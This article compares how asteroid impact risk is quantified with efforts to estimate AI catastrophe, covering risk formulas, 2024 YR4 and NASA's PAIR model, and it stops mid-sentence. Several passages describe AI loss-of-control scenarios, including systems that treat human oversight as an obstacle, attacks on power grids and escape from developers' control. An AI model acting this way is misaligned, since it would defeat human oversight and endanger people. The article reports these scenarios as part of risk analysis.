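# What asteroid risk assessment shows about the limits of quantifying AI catastrophe

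## What a catastrophe risk estimate is made of

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do serious harm to people all over the world and perhaps threaten civilization. Asteroid impacts are a long-standing example, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the US Congress asked for a joint assessment of several such risks. The resulting report by the research organization RAND (2024) covers AI, asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and abrupt climate change. The report gives estimates of likelihood and consequences only "where feasible".

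Most people assume that the risk of an asteroid catastrophe can be quantified. Astronomers can count the objects and physicists can compute the energy of a collision, so the resulting estimate resembles an insurer's estimate for floods. Specialists have no comparable estimate for AI that they agree on. How much the two cases differ depends on what goes into a risk estimate, and much of that comes from outside astronomy and computer science.

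### Probability, exposure and vulnerability

Many risk analysts use a definition that dates from the debates over nuclear power. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) begins with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? It defines risk as the whole table of possible events, or scenarios, each listed with its probability and consequence. In symbols, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. A hazard, by contrast, is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner.

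Disaster researchers often condense the table into one number, the expected loss. Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2017), in *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, write it for an asteroid as

R = P × ψ × V(S)

P is the probability of the impact. ψ (psi) is exposure, here the number of people in the area at risk. V is vulnerability, the share of those people who die, and it rises with the severity S of the blast, heat or other effect. The total risk is the sum of this product over every possible event.

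For the weakest class of tornado-strength wind, Rumpf and colleagues assumed that the gust throws 1% of people outdoors against something or hits them with flying objects, and that 2% of those people die. They estimated that 22% of humanity is outdoors at any moment, so the vulnerability is 0.22 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000044, or 44 deaths per million people exposed. The 22% is part measurement and part guess. Surveys gave about 13% for Western countries, and the researchers doubled that for everyone else. They could at least compare their assumptions with American tornado records. The next class of wind was 26 times as deadly per tornado in those records, while their vulnerability figure was 33 times as high as for the weakest class.

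Very different risks can, however, have the same expected loss. An event with one chance in a hundred per year of killing 1,000 people has an expected loss of ten deaths a year, and so does an event with one chance in ten million per year of killing 100 million. Kaplan and Garrick therefore consider "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk. They prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Since analysts are also unsure where the curve lies, a full description requires a family of curves.

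The US National Academies' study of asteroid surveys and defenses, *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), cites a model's estimate of 91 expected deaths a year worldwide from asteroids. About half of these come from impacts above the global catastrophe threshold, the size at which modelers assume an impact would harm civilization as a whole. Asteroids kill nobody in nearly every year, and that half of the average represents an enormous number of deaths that would happen all at once, if at all.

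Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident that it will happen as that you would draw a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Small asteroids strike Earth often enough for their frequency to be measured. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so any probability given for one is a degree of belief, however much evidence supports it. The same is true of estimates of how a large impact would affect modern civilization, which has never experienced one.

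The table of scenarios is never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power plants, said they worried less about the accidents it listed than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a last line, "other", and asking what probability to give it, given that none of the scenarios it covers has happened yet. For asteroids, this line may cover fairly few physical scenarios, because an impact can affect a planet in only a limited number of ways. For AI, it could hold a large part of the risk, because AI's abilities change from year to year.

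### From the event to recovery

Several steps lead from an event to its final toll, and each can turn out better or worse. The table lists these steps for a large asteroid and for one imaginable AI disaster, an attack on power grids.

| Link | Asteroid impact | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | A large asteroid reaches Earth | An AI system breaks into the computers that run power grids, on a person's orders or against its developers' intentions |
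| Physical or technical harm | Blast, heat, a crater, perhaps a tsunami | Control systems fail and power stations shut down |
| People directly hurt | Deaths and injuries around the impact | Deaths in hospitals and accidents during the blackout |
| Environment or infrastructure fails | Dust dims the sun and harvests shrink | Water, fuel and food deliveries stop |
| Society responds | Governments share food, or hoard it and fight | Engineers restore the grids, or governments blame a rival and retaliate |
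| Civilization recovers or does not | Farming and trade resume, or the decline lasts | People regain control of the systems, or never do |

The consequence model is the part of an estimate that gives the harm if the event happens. The formula suits direct injuries well, because exposure is the population within reach of the blast and vulnerability comes from data on what pressure and wind do to the human body. It is harder to apply to a worldwide harvest failure. Everyone on Earth is exposed, but vulnerability is the share of people who die when food runs short, which depends on stocks, trade and politics. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) observed that few nations store a year's worth of food, and found society's resilience to such a shock "very difficult to estimate".

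Resilience is a standard idea in work on ordinary disasters. The United Nations site PreventionWeb (2015) defines it as the capacity to anticipate, absorb or buffer losses and to recover. The UN disaster agency's official definition, *Disaster risk assessment* (UNDRR, 2017), also includes evaluating people's capacity to cope. Neither resilience nor coping capacity has a separate term in P × ψ × V(S), so an analyst who wants to count them has to include them in vulnerability, where a reader may not notice how much they affect the estimate.

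Asteroid specialists' tools stop at different points along the chain. Two scales rank the danger from newly found objects, the Torino scale for the public and the Palermo scale for experts. As Rumpf and colleagues point out, both use the energy of the collision as a stand-in for its severity and do not calculate consequences. NASA's Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk model (PAIR) goes much further. It simulates millions of possible impacts and computes an "affected population" for each (Wheeler, Coates and colleagues, 2026, *Introduction to Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*). This figure weights people by the severity of the damage around them, from 10% of the inhabitants where windows shatter to 100% where the devastation is complete, rather than counting deaths. PAIR also covers global effects, such as a cooler climate, but enters them as an estimated fraction of the world's population.

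### Asteroids and AI as sources of danger

Near-Earth objects (NEOs) are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Most are rock, some are metal, and others are loose, icy material. They typically arrive at about 20 kilometers per second, which gives a kilogram of rock roughly fifty times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. Specialists therefore compare them by impact energy, the kinetic energy on entering the atmosphere, in megatons of TNT (Mt). According to Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), objects of 20 to 50 meters usually explode in the air but can break windows and injure people, as one did over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, while one of 50 to 140 meters could destroy a city. Morrison and colleagues put the impact that killed off the dinosaurs at more than 100 million Mt. Objects much smaller than that one could still raise enough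 dust to cut harvests around the world.

Planetary defense is the work of finding, tracking and assessing these objects, and of preventing their impacts or preparing for them. Boslough (2019) lists its parts, including telescope surveys, orbit calculations, models of impacts and explosions, studies of how to deflect or break up an asteroid, and emergency exercises. One can estimate a budget for each of these, but Boslough notes that the losses they prevent are harder to estimate. Estimates of those losses depend on the consequence model.

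AI catastrophe means mass death, or a lasting loss of human control over the future, caused by AI systems or their misuse. In misuse, a person intends the harm and an AI system helps, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, classes cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Another category, systemic risks, covers wider effects, such as those on the labor market.

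*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the routes that researchers have proposed from AI to global catastrophe. People might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI might advance dangerous fields such as bioscience faster than anyone can govern them. The scenario most directly linked to extinction is loss of control over a system that plans better than humans do. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and alter the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many leading researchers think this highly unlikely.

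Misuse and loss of control require different evidence to estimate. The probability of misuse depends on how many people want to do great harm and how much AI adds to what they could already do. The probability of loss of control depends on how future systems will behave and whether their developers notice dangerous behavior in time. Asteroid estimates involve neither problem, because an asteroid has no aims, does not adapt to defenses, and was not made by people.

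### The size of a catastrophe

A probability of "catastrophe" means little without a threshold for how bad the event must be, and researchers have not agreed on one. Morrison and colleagues set it at the death of more than a quarter of humanity, which today would be about two billion people. They thought such a disaster would probably destabilize civilization but not threaten the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two lower thresholds. The Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, while Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The choice determines whether a global catastrophe has happened in modern times. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, by the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh gives. That meets Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold, but it was only 1 to 5% of the people then alive, too few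 to meet the other two.

Other definitions do not count deaths. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, defines global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilization, and notes that some colleagues study only human extinction. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An analyst who uses a threshold such as 10% of the population needs a death toll, while one who uses Baum's definition has to judge how much strain civilization can take and, to gauge the severity of the catastrophe, what happens after a collapse. Baum finds no clear answer to either question. Analysts also cannot convert one definition into another, because a quarter of humanity could conceivably die while most governments keep working.

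AI laws set the threshold for catastrophe many orders of magnitude lower. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are trained with very large amounts of computing power. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act at first set the threshold at 100 people. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California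 Makeover* (2026), an amendment lowered it to more than 50, matching California's, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The two thresholds, 50 people and two billion, differ by a factor of 40 million. The low one suits the California law's purpose, which is mainly to make companies publish their safety procedures and report incidents, since a state would want to hear of a danger long before it threatened the world. But it can mislead when AI risk is compared with asteroid risk. In 1908 an object exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened a vast area of forest. Morrison and colleagues calculate that a blast of that size would kill about 14,000 people on average, given the world's mean population density at the time of their study. That is hundreds of times California's threshold, yet it is a local disaster by every definition in the asteroid literature. Anyone comparing a probability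 of AI catastrophe with one for asteroids first has to check that both refer to harm on the same scale.

Researchers disagree about whether asteroids make a good standard of comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call asteroid impact an "interesting exception" among existential risks, the one whose probability people can calculate, because it involves "a purely physical system". Baum (2018), in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, argues that asteroid risk is not so well understood, because its human consequences are so uncertain, and that if this is true of asteroids, then nuclear war and pandemics are not well understood either. Baum does not mention AI here, but the reasoning easily extends to it. The disagreement is partly about different parts of the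 estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind how often large objects strike and how much dust they raise, while Baum asks what people would do under a darkened sky.

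## How the chance of an asteroid impact and its local damage are calculated

The early steps of an asteroid risk estimate can fairly be described as "a purely physical system". Human decisions don't affect how often asteroids cross Earth's path, and the reach of a blast depends mainly on its energy and altitude. Estimates for these steps still vary, some by a factor of ten or more, but more observation can usually narrow the range.

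### How often asteroids strike

Astronomers estimate impact rates by counting the traces of past impacts, or by counting the asteroids in orbits near Earth's and working out how often one should hit.

Small objects reach Earth often, so their traces are the easiest to count. A rock a few meters across usually breaks up high in the atmosphere, in a fireball bright enough for satellites to record. NASA's fireball database covers about 80% of Earth's surface. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026) uses 343 entries from this database, dated February 1994 to January 2026, that each include an energy and a trajectory.

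To get from energies to sizes, researchers need assumptions about the object. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, convert 12 impact records from Earth, the Moon, Mars and Jupiter into a common rate for objects over 10 meters wide. Where a record gives an energy E, they treat the object as a sphere of density ρ and speed v, which gives a diameter of

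D = [12E / (πρv²)]^(1/3)

An object's estimated diameter depends on the cube root of its energy, so an eightfold error in the energy causes only a twofold error in the diameter. A power law is then used to extrapolate each record from the sizes it covers to 10 meters. Under this law, the rate of impacts by objects wider than D is proportional to D^(−b). If b is 2.7, a common value for Earth's fireballs, objects ten times as wide strike about 500 times less often.

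Craters are harder to interpret. Researchers find new ones on the Moon by comparing photographs of the same ground taken from orbit at different times. By Cheng and Scolnic's scaling, a lunar crater 10 meters across is probably 17 to 44 times as wide as the object that made it, so the object was between about 23 and 59 centimeters wide. Extrapolating to 10-meter objects turns that range into a ninefold difference in the estimated rate. Their lunar records, which also include flashes of light from small impacts, differ from one another by a factor of about 100.

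The other method starts with a count of known objects. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 comets. Telescopes miss many objects, especially small and dark ones, so researchers build population models that correct for these gaps. They then follow the orbits of simulated objects and count the collisions.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated how often objects at least 140 meters wide hit Earth. They simulated five million such objects over 150 years, and three hit Earth. Three impacts in 750 million object-years is a chance of four in a billion per object per year. By mid-2023, surveys had found 10,502 real objects of this size, about 46% of the total according to the average of three estimates, which implies that about 22,800 exist. Multiplying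 that total by the chance per object gives 9.1 chances in 100,000 per year, or one impact about every 11,000 years.

Six undergraduates did the calculation as a semester project, running about 780 hours of queries on their own computers. They found only three collisions, so one fewer would have lowered the rate to 6 in 100,000 and one more would have raised it to 12 in 100,000. The order of magnitude is easier to trust because other methods give similar results. Nugent and colleagues list estimates going back to 1941, most of them between 1 and 10 in 100,000 per year. Two from the 2020s are both 4 in 100,000, and the highest, from 1997, is 50 in 100,000.

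If surveys had been missing some large class of asteroids, these estimates should have shifted as telescopes improved. Nugent and colleagues infer that the undiscovered objects move much like the known ones, except for those from outside the solar system, of which astronomers had found only two at the time of the study. Comets from the outer solar system are another source of uncertainty, since they can arrive three times as fast as a typical asteroid, with nine times the energy for the same mass. Estimates have also varied more for objects over a kilometer wide, the ones most relevant to a global catastrophe, perhaps because so few exist.

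The two methods disagree for small objects. Cheng and Scolnic's four records for Earth imply an impact by an object over 10 meters wide every 2 to 14 years, which is between 2 and 21 times the modeled rate. A companion paper, *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. I* (2026), uses simulated orbits to estimate one about every 30 years. Half of that rate comes from comet-like objects, and this half is based on a single simulated collision that the researchers scaled up to about five. Nobody has yet explained the gap. It matters little for catastrophe, because a 10-meter object does little damage on the ground, but estimates for larger objects could contain a similar error. That error would be harder to notice for objects over 140 meters wide, because nobody has observed one hit Earth.

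### How an orbit becomes a probability

Once telescopes have found an asteroid, its orbit matters more than the average rate for judging its chance of impact. No asteroid over 140 meters discovered so far has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Nugent and colleagues note that one could therefore reduce the risk by the share already discovered, which is 38 to 55% depending on the estimate.

Each observation measures the asteroid's position in the sky with a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the same observations. These orbits spread out when astronomers project them years ahead, and the asteroid's possible positions on a given date form a region called the uncertainty region. It is typically long and thin, because astronomers know the plane of the orbit well but are less sure how far along it the asteroid will be.

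The impact probability is the share of an asteroid's possible orbits that end in a collision. One way to find it is to simulate many copies of the asteroid, each on a slightly different orbit, and count the hits. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) did this for a possible collision between the asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Moon. 410 of the simulated copies hit the Moon, giving a probability of 4.1%.

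A rough version for Earth needs only a division:

impact probability ≈ Earth's diameter ÷ length of the uncertainty region

The impact probability is Earth's width, 12,742 kilometers, divided by the length of the region where the asteroid could be. A probability of 1% corresponds to a region about 1.3 million kilometers long, more than three times the distance to the Moon, and 3.1% to one of about 410,000 kilometers. This calculation assumes that Earth lies inside the region and that all positions along it are equally likely. It also ignores Earth's gravity, which pulls in some objects that would otherwise narrowly miss.

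The same division explains why the probability often rises before it falls to zero. According to B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk*, new observations shorten the region, and Earth takes up a larger share of it as long as Earth is still inside. The probability therefore rises even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. If the region shrank to 64,000 kilometers with Earth still inside, the probability would reach 20%. Once further observations place Earth outside the region, the probability drops to almost zero.

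For most asteroids that reach a 3.1% chance of impact, the probability rises for a while and then falls to zero, but that is no reason to discount a high value. If the calculations are sound, about one in 32 of these asteroids does hit, and its probability keeps rising to 100%.

### The case of 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance. Automated systems soon calculated that it could hit Earth on December 22, 2032. Its brightness suggested that it was 40 to 90 meters wide, large enough to severely damage a city or region.

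A center at NASA, another at ESA and a third called NEODyS calculated the probability independently. Farnocchia (2025) recounts in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* that their results differed slightly as the figure approached 1%. The centers compared how each weighted the data and rejected outliers, and agreed to cross 1% at the same time. They did so on January 27, 2025, when the probability reached 1.3%, according to Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025) in *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a potential impact.

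Farnocchia also worked out how often an object of this size should reach a 1% chance of impact. Objects of this size hit Earth about once in 5,000 years, and only one in a hundred objects with a 1% chance hits, so such an object should turn up about once in 50 years. Farnocchia expected further observations to push the probability below 0.1%, but in one of the simulated futures it rose above 20%.

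By then 2024 YR4 was moving away and fading. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers used larger and larger telescopes and searched old images. One image from December 25, before the discovery, showed a faint streak. Its position was imprecise but still useful, because the asteroid had been so close to Earth at the time. Between February 9 and 15 the full Moon prevented new observations.

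The estimated probability of impact peaked at 3.1% on February 18. ESA's figure peaked at 2.8%, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). On February 19, observations by the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the probability, and by February 25 it was down to 0.001%. According to Faggioli and colleagues, on March 8 the centers formally ruled out an impact in 2032.

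Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a small chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it on February 18 and 26, 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the asteroid's predicted position along the uncertainty region before and after these observations. The earlier estimate was 269,000 kilometers from Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 kilometers. The positions that would lead to a lunar impact formed a window 2,630 kilometers wide, between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometers from Earth.

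A bell curve with that center and spread puts about 4.2% of the probability inside the window, close to the 4.3% that NASA (2026) calculated. After the Webb observations, the estimate was 280,610 kilometers, with a standard error of 720 kilometers. The nearest edge of the window was now 28 standard errors away, so the probability was effectively zero. The estimate had moved by only half the old standard error. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center. De Wit and colleagues also ruled out any collision with Earth over the next 100 years, including one in 2047 that had been barely possible. News reports from late 2026 that still call a lunar impact possible are out of date.

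Such a quick answer is possible only if telescopes can follow the asteroid. De Wit and colleagues calculated that a 10-meter asteroid on the same orbit would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1%. Without Webb, astronomers would not have been able to determine whether it would hit. New survey telescopes will find many more small asteroids, and astronomers may lack the telescope time to follow them all.

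### The Torino and Palermo scales

The Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10, combines the probability of an impact with its energy. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which requires at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. For an object of its size, the level returns to 0 once the probability falls below one in 1,000, according to Star Walk's *Dangerous Asteroid 2024 YR4*. Only Apophis has rated higher, reaching level 4 in 2004. Its probability peaked at almost 3%, similar to the peak for 2024 YR4, but it is about 375 meters wide. The alert lasted a few days, until astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery.

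The Palermo scale compares an object with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object of at least the same energy hits first. Its formula is

PS = log₁₀ [P / (f × T)], with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the impact probability, T is the number of years until the possible impact, E is the energy in megatons, and f is the assumed yearly rate of impacts at least that energetic. A rating of 0 means the object poses the same risk as the background, and each point lower means a tenth of the risk. In November 2026, a newly found asteroid, 2026 WM3, entered ESA's list of possible impactors with a rating of −3.5, or about one three-thousandth of the background risk. Nearly all of the list's 2,221 entries will probably be removed as observations improve.

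Both scales help astronomers decide which objects to observe first.

### From an asteroid to the people affected

NASA demonstrates its PAIR model on invented asteroids that specialists use for exercises at the Planetary Defense Conference. The exercise for the May 2027 conference features an asteroid named 2026 PDC27 and starts with an assessment dated August 1, 2026. *Impact Risk Assessment* (Wheeler, Coates and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of an impact on July 10, 2038 at 19%. The possible impact points form a line from the North Pacific across the United States, Canada and the Atlantic to southern France, Italy, Greece and Turkey.

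PAIR begins with the asteroid's properties. In the scenario, Webb has measured the asteroid's diameter as 82 meters, give or take 2.5, and identified it as a stony type. Its density could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.7 grams per cubic centimeter, since it may be solid rock or a loose pile of rubble with up to 60% empty space. Its strength is also unknown. PAIR therefore draws 5,000 combinations of size, density, strength and other properties, with likelier values drawn more often. It simulates each combination at 5,000 possible points of entry, for a total of 25 million impacts.

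The next step is to calculate the asteroid's kinetic energy as it enters the atmosphere. The median mass is about 640 million kilograms and the speed is about 18 kilometers per second. Half the mass times the speed squared is 1.0 × 10¹⁷ joules, or 25 megatons of TNT (Mt). The energy could range from roughly 10 to 50 Mt, mostly because the asteroid's density is uncertain.

With these numbers the Palermo formula gives a rating of about 0.8, seven times the background. The formula assumes an impact of at least 25 Mt about every 440 years. Farnocchia puts the interval between impacts of objects like 2024 YR4, which is smaller, at about 5,000 years. The formula therefore makes an asteroid like this look less exceptional than it would be. This has little effect on rankings, because every object is rated with the same formula.

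PAIR then simulates the asteroid's passage through the air. Pressure builds up on its front until it breaks apart and releases most of its energy in an explosion called an airburst. The asteroid gets closer to the ground before bursting if its path is steeper or its rock is stronger. 2026 PDC27 would arrive steeply over North America and would most likely burst at an altitude of 10 to 20 kilometers. Over the Mediterranean, its path would be shallower, and it would more likely burst at 15 to 30 kilometers.

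PAIR uses the energy and altitude of the burst to calculate how far the blast wave and the heat reach. It measures the blast by overpressure, the pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). The exercise's online dashboard, published by NASA (2026), gives a median radius of 42 kilometers for shattered windows and 9 kilometers for the collapse of most homes. In the worst simulated case, windows break up to 94 kilometers away. Heat matters much less for an asteroid of this size, causing second-degree burns or worse in populated places in only 4.4% of the simulated impacts.

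For impacts at sea, PAIR also estimates the height of the tsunami and how far it floods each stretch of coast. It counts up to 10% of the people in the flooded area as affected, depending on the depth of the water. Airbursts of this size rarely raise large waves, and the tsunami risk in this case is negligible. PAIR's component for global effects also adds nothing to the risk, because the impact energy is far too low to cause them.

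The last step places the damage on a map of the world's population. PAIR divides the area around the burst into four zones, each determined by whichever of blast and heat reaches further, and counts a fixed percentage of the people in each as affected. The dashboard gives the average number of people within each radius, and from these one can reconstruct the average for the whole exercise:

| Zone | Typical blast damage | People in the zone, on average | Share counted | People affected |
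|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, 1–2 psi | Windows shatter, some structural damage | 84,600 | 10% | 8,500 |
| Severe, 2–4 psi | Widespread structural damage | 39,400 | 30% | 11,800 |
| Critical, 4–10 psi | Most homes collapse | 9,800 | 60% | 5,900 |
| Unsurvivable, over 10 psi | Complete devastation | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Total | | 134,000 | | 26,400 |

On average, 134,000 people live within the damaged area, and PAIR counts about 26,000 of them as affected. Only 200 are in the zone where the model assumes nobody survives. The percentage of people counted as affected in each zone is a matter of judgment. If the model counted 20% of people in the outermost zone instead of 10%, the total would rise by about a third without any change in the physics.

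The average of 26,000 people affected comes largely from a few impacts near cities. About half of the simulated impacts affect nobody, mostly because they happen over the ocean, so the median is zero. About 39% affect more than 1,000 people, 5% more than 100,000, and 0.3% more than a million. The worst case affects 3.1 million, and the most populous place on the line is Montreal. These percentages are points on the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

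All of these figures assume that the asteroid hits Earth. Multiplying 26,000 by the 19% chance of impact gives an overall expectation of about 5,000 affected people.

The count leaves out several kinds of harm. For each simulated impact, PAIR uses only the hazard that affects the most people, so if a blast hits a coastal town and a tsunami floods villages further along, it may not count the villagers. The population data are from 2020, 18 years before the impact date. The dashboard also excludes damage to infrastructure and "cascading hazards", which are further disasters set off by the first. It therefore omits people harmed when a hospital loses power or a chemical plant leaks after the blast. For an 82-meter asteroid, these omissions might change the toll considerably, but the disaster would still be regional.

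### What closer observation changes

An earlier exercise, for the May 2025 conference, shows how much a spacecraft could add. At its start, Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Risk Assessment*, had only telescope data on an invented asteroid with a 1.6% chance of impact in 2041. The second stage takes place in April 2028. By then a spacecraft has flown past the asteroid and measured its shape and volume, and an impact is certain. A second *Impact Risk Assessment* by Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2025) gives the new estimates:

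| | Before the flyby | After the flyby |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of impact | 1.6% | 100% |
| Diameter | 50–280 m | 140–160 m |
| Density | 1.1–3.8 g/cm³ | 1.1–3.8 g/cm³ |
| Impact energy | 3–720 Mt | 45–160 Mt |
| People affected on average, if it hits | 52,000 | 490,000 |
| People affected on average, overall | 830 | 490,000 |

The highest possible energy was 240 times the lowest before the flyby and less than four times the lowest after it. Nearly all of that improvement came from measuring the diameter more precisely, because mass grows with the cube of the diameter. The remaining uncertainty is mainly in the density. The flyby did not narrow the range of possible densities because the spacecraft measured the asteroid's volume but not its mass.

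Better data raised the expected harm to about 590 times the first figure. A factor of about 63 came from the impact becoming certain, and the remaining factor of 9 came from new estimates of the asteroid's size and the impact location. At first, the possible impact points ran from the Barents Sea through Africa to the South Pacific, and about half of the simulated impacts harmed nobody. By the second stage, the possible impact points had narrowed to a strip about 470 kilometers long over Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where every simulated impact affected at least tens of thousands of people.

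Each set of observations narrows the predicted impact location, and a single good measurement can settle the asteroid's size. Wheeler and colleagues expect the asteroid's strength, the way it breaks up and the resulting damage to stay uncertain for much longer. In the exercise, when the impact was certain and 13 years away, estimates of the number of people affected still ranged from about 30,000 to more than a million. Radar might improve the size estimate in the last days before an impact, but the extent of the damage would remain uncertain until the asteroid hit.

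## How a large impact is assumed to become a global catastrophe

An asteroid large enough to threaten civilization would kill most of its victims far from where it hit. Morrison and colleagues considered an impact of about a million megatons, roughly the energy of an asteroid 2 kilometers wide. Their formula for blast damage, scaled up from the Tunguska explosion, gave about 20 million deaths. They put deaths from famine and social breakdown at 1.5 billion, but had no formula for that number. They assumed an impact of this size would cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity.

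Scientists can calculate some of the steps between the explosion and the famine, using climate models to estimate how much a given amount of dust would cool the planet and crop models to estimate how much less food would grow. The number of people who would then die is still an assumption, much as it was in 1993.

### From dust to failed harvests

A large impact vaporizes the asteroid and some of the ground beneath it. The vapor rises in a plume and condenses into tiny particles high in the atmosphere, above the rain that would wash them out. The particles spread around the world and block sunlight for a year or more. Fires can add soot, which absorbs sunlight efficiently, and some kinds of rock release sulfur, which forms a reflective haze like the one after a major volcanic eruption. With less light, warmth and rain, harvests shrink. Nugent and colleagues also list acid rain and poisoning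 by heavy metals from the asteroid. They note that models of global effects are hard to validate because there is so little data.

The asteroid Bennu, which is about 500 meters wide, has a 1-in-2,700 chance of hitting Earth in September 2182. Dai and Timmermann (2025), in *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, simulated the aftermath of impacts by asteroids of roughly this size. They used a climate model that includes the chemistry of the atmosphere and the growth of plants on land and in the sea. They added 100, 200, 300 or 400 million tons of dust at an altitude of about 50 kilometers and followed the effects for four years. These were the largest changes with 400 million tons:

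| Global measure | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed at the surface | −28% |
| Surface temperature | −4.0 °C |
| Rain and snow | −15% |
| Ozone layer | −32% |
| Plant growth on land | −36% |
| Plant growth in the ocean | −25% |

Nearly 90% of the dust stayed in the air for almost a year, but less than 10% was left after two. The cooling lasted longer, and although temperatures were within 1 °C of normal after two years, they had not fully recovered after four.

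The model also simulates eight kinds of crops. Global yields fell by about half during late spring and early summer in the Northern Hemisphere, mainly because of losses in East Asia. In autumn they rose above normal because of larger harvests in western Europe. At sea, iron in the falling dust fertilized large blooms of algae, which Dai and Timmermann think could ease a food crisis for several years.

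The 4 °C cooling is for an asteroid considerably larger than Bennu. Dai and Timmermann's dust amounts correspond to asteroids between 465 and 739 meters wide. They match an upper limit of about 1,000 million tons for a 1-kilometer asteroid, scaled down in proportion to volume. By the same scaling, an asteroid 500 meters wide, about as wide as Bennu, would raise 125 million tons. The simulations gave a cooling of 1.6 °C for 100 million tons and 2.7 °C for 200 million, so Bennu would cause a cooling of slightly under 2 °C.

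The amount of dust is poorly known. Researchers estimate it by extrapolating from the layer of debris left by the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs, which was about 10 kilometers wide, to much smaller asteroids. The simulations also assume that the asteroid hits land, although oceans cover about 70% of Earth. An asteroid of this size would raise little dust if it fell into deep water, but it would send up mostly water vapor, which could damage the ozone layer.

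Dai and Timmermann left out soot and sulfur, which would make the cooling stronger and longer. Soot alone could matter as much as the dust. A 1-kilometer asteroid that hit land might produce up to 28 million tons of soot, and Dai and Timmermann cite nuclear war simulations in which a similar amount cools the planet by up to about 4 °C. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* reports a much weaker effect, with 20 million tons lowering the global temperature by half a degree at most. Researchers agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size, but very large amounts of soot cause severe cooling in any model. *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, a study of the dinosaur-era impact, estimates 6 to 9 °C of cooling on land from 500 million tons.

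None of these simulations includes people. Dai and Timmermann conclude that the loss of plant growth would threaten the world's food supply, but they do not estimate how many people would go hungry or die.

### The curve that turns energy into people

NASA nevertheless needed an estimate of the harm to people when it considered extending its asteroid searches to smaller objects. Expert teams took up that question in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) and again in NASA's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (2017). For impacts large enough to affect the whole world, they used a curve that converts impact energy directly into a share of humanity. NASA's PAIR model adopted the same curve. Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2023), in *Impact Risk Assessment Briefing*, print it as a table,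 and these are some of its rows:

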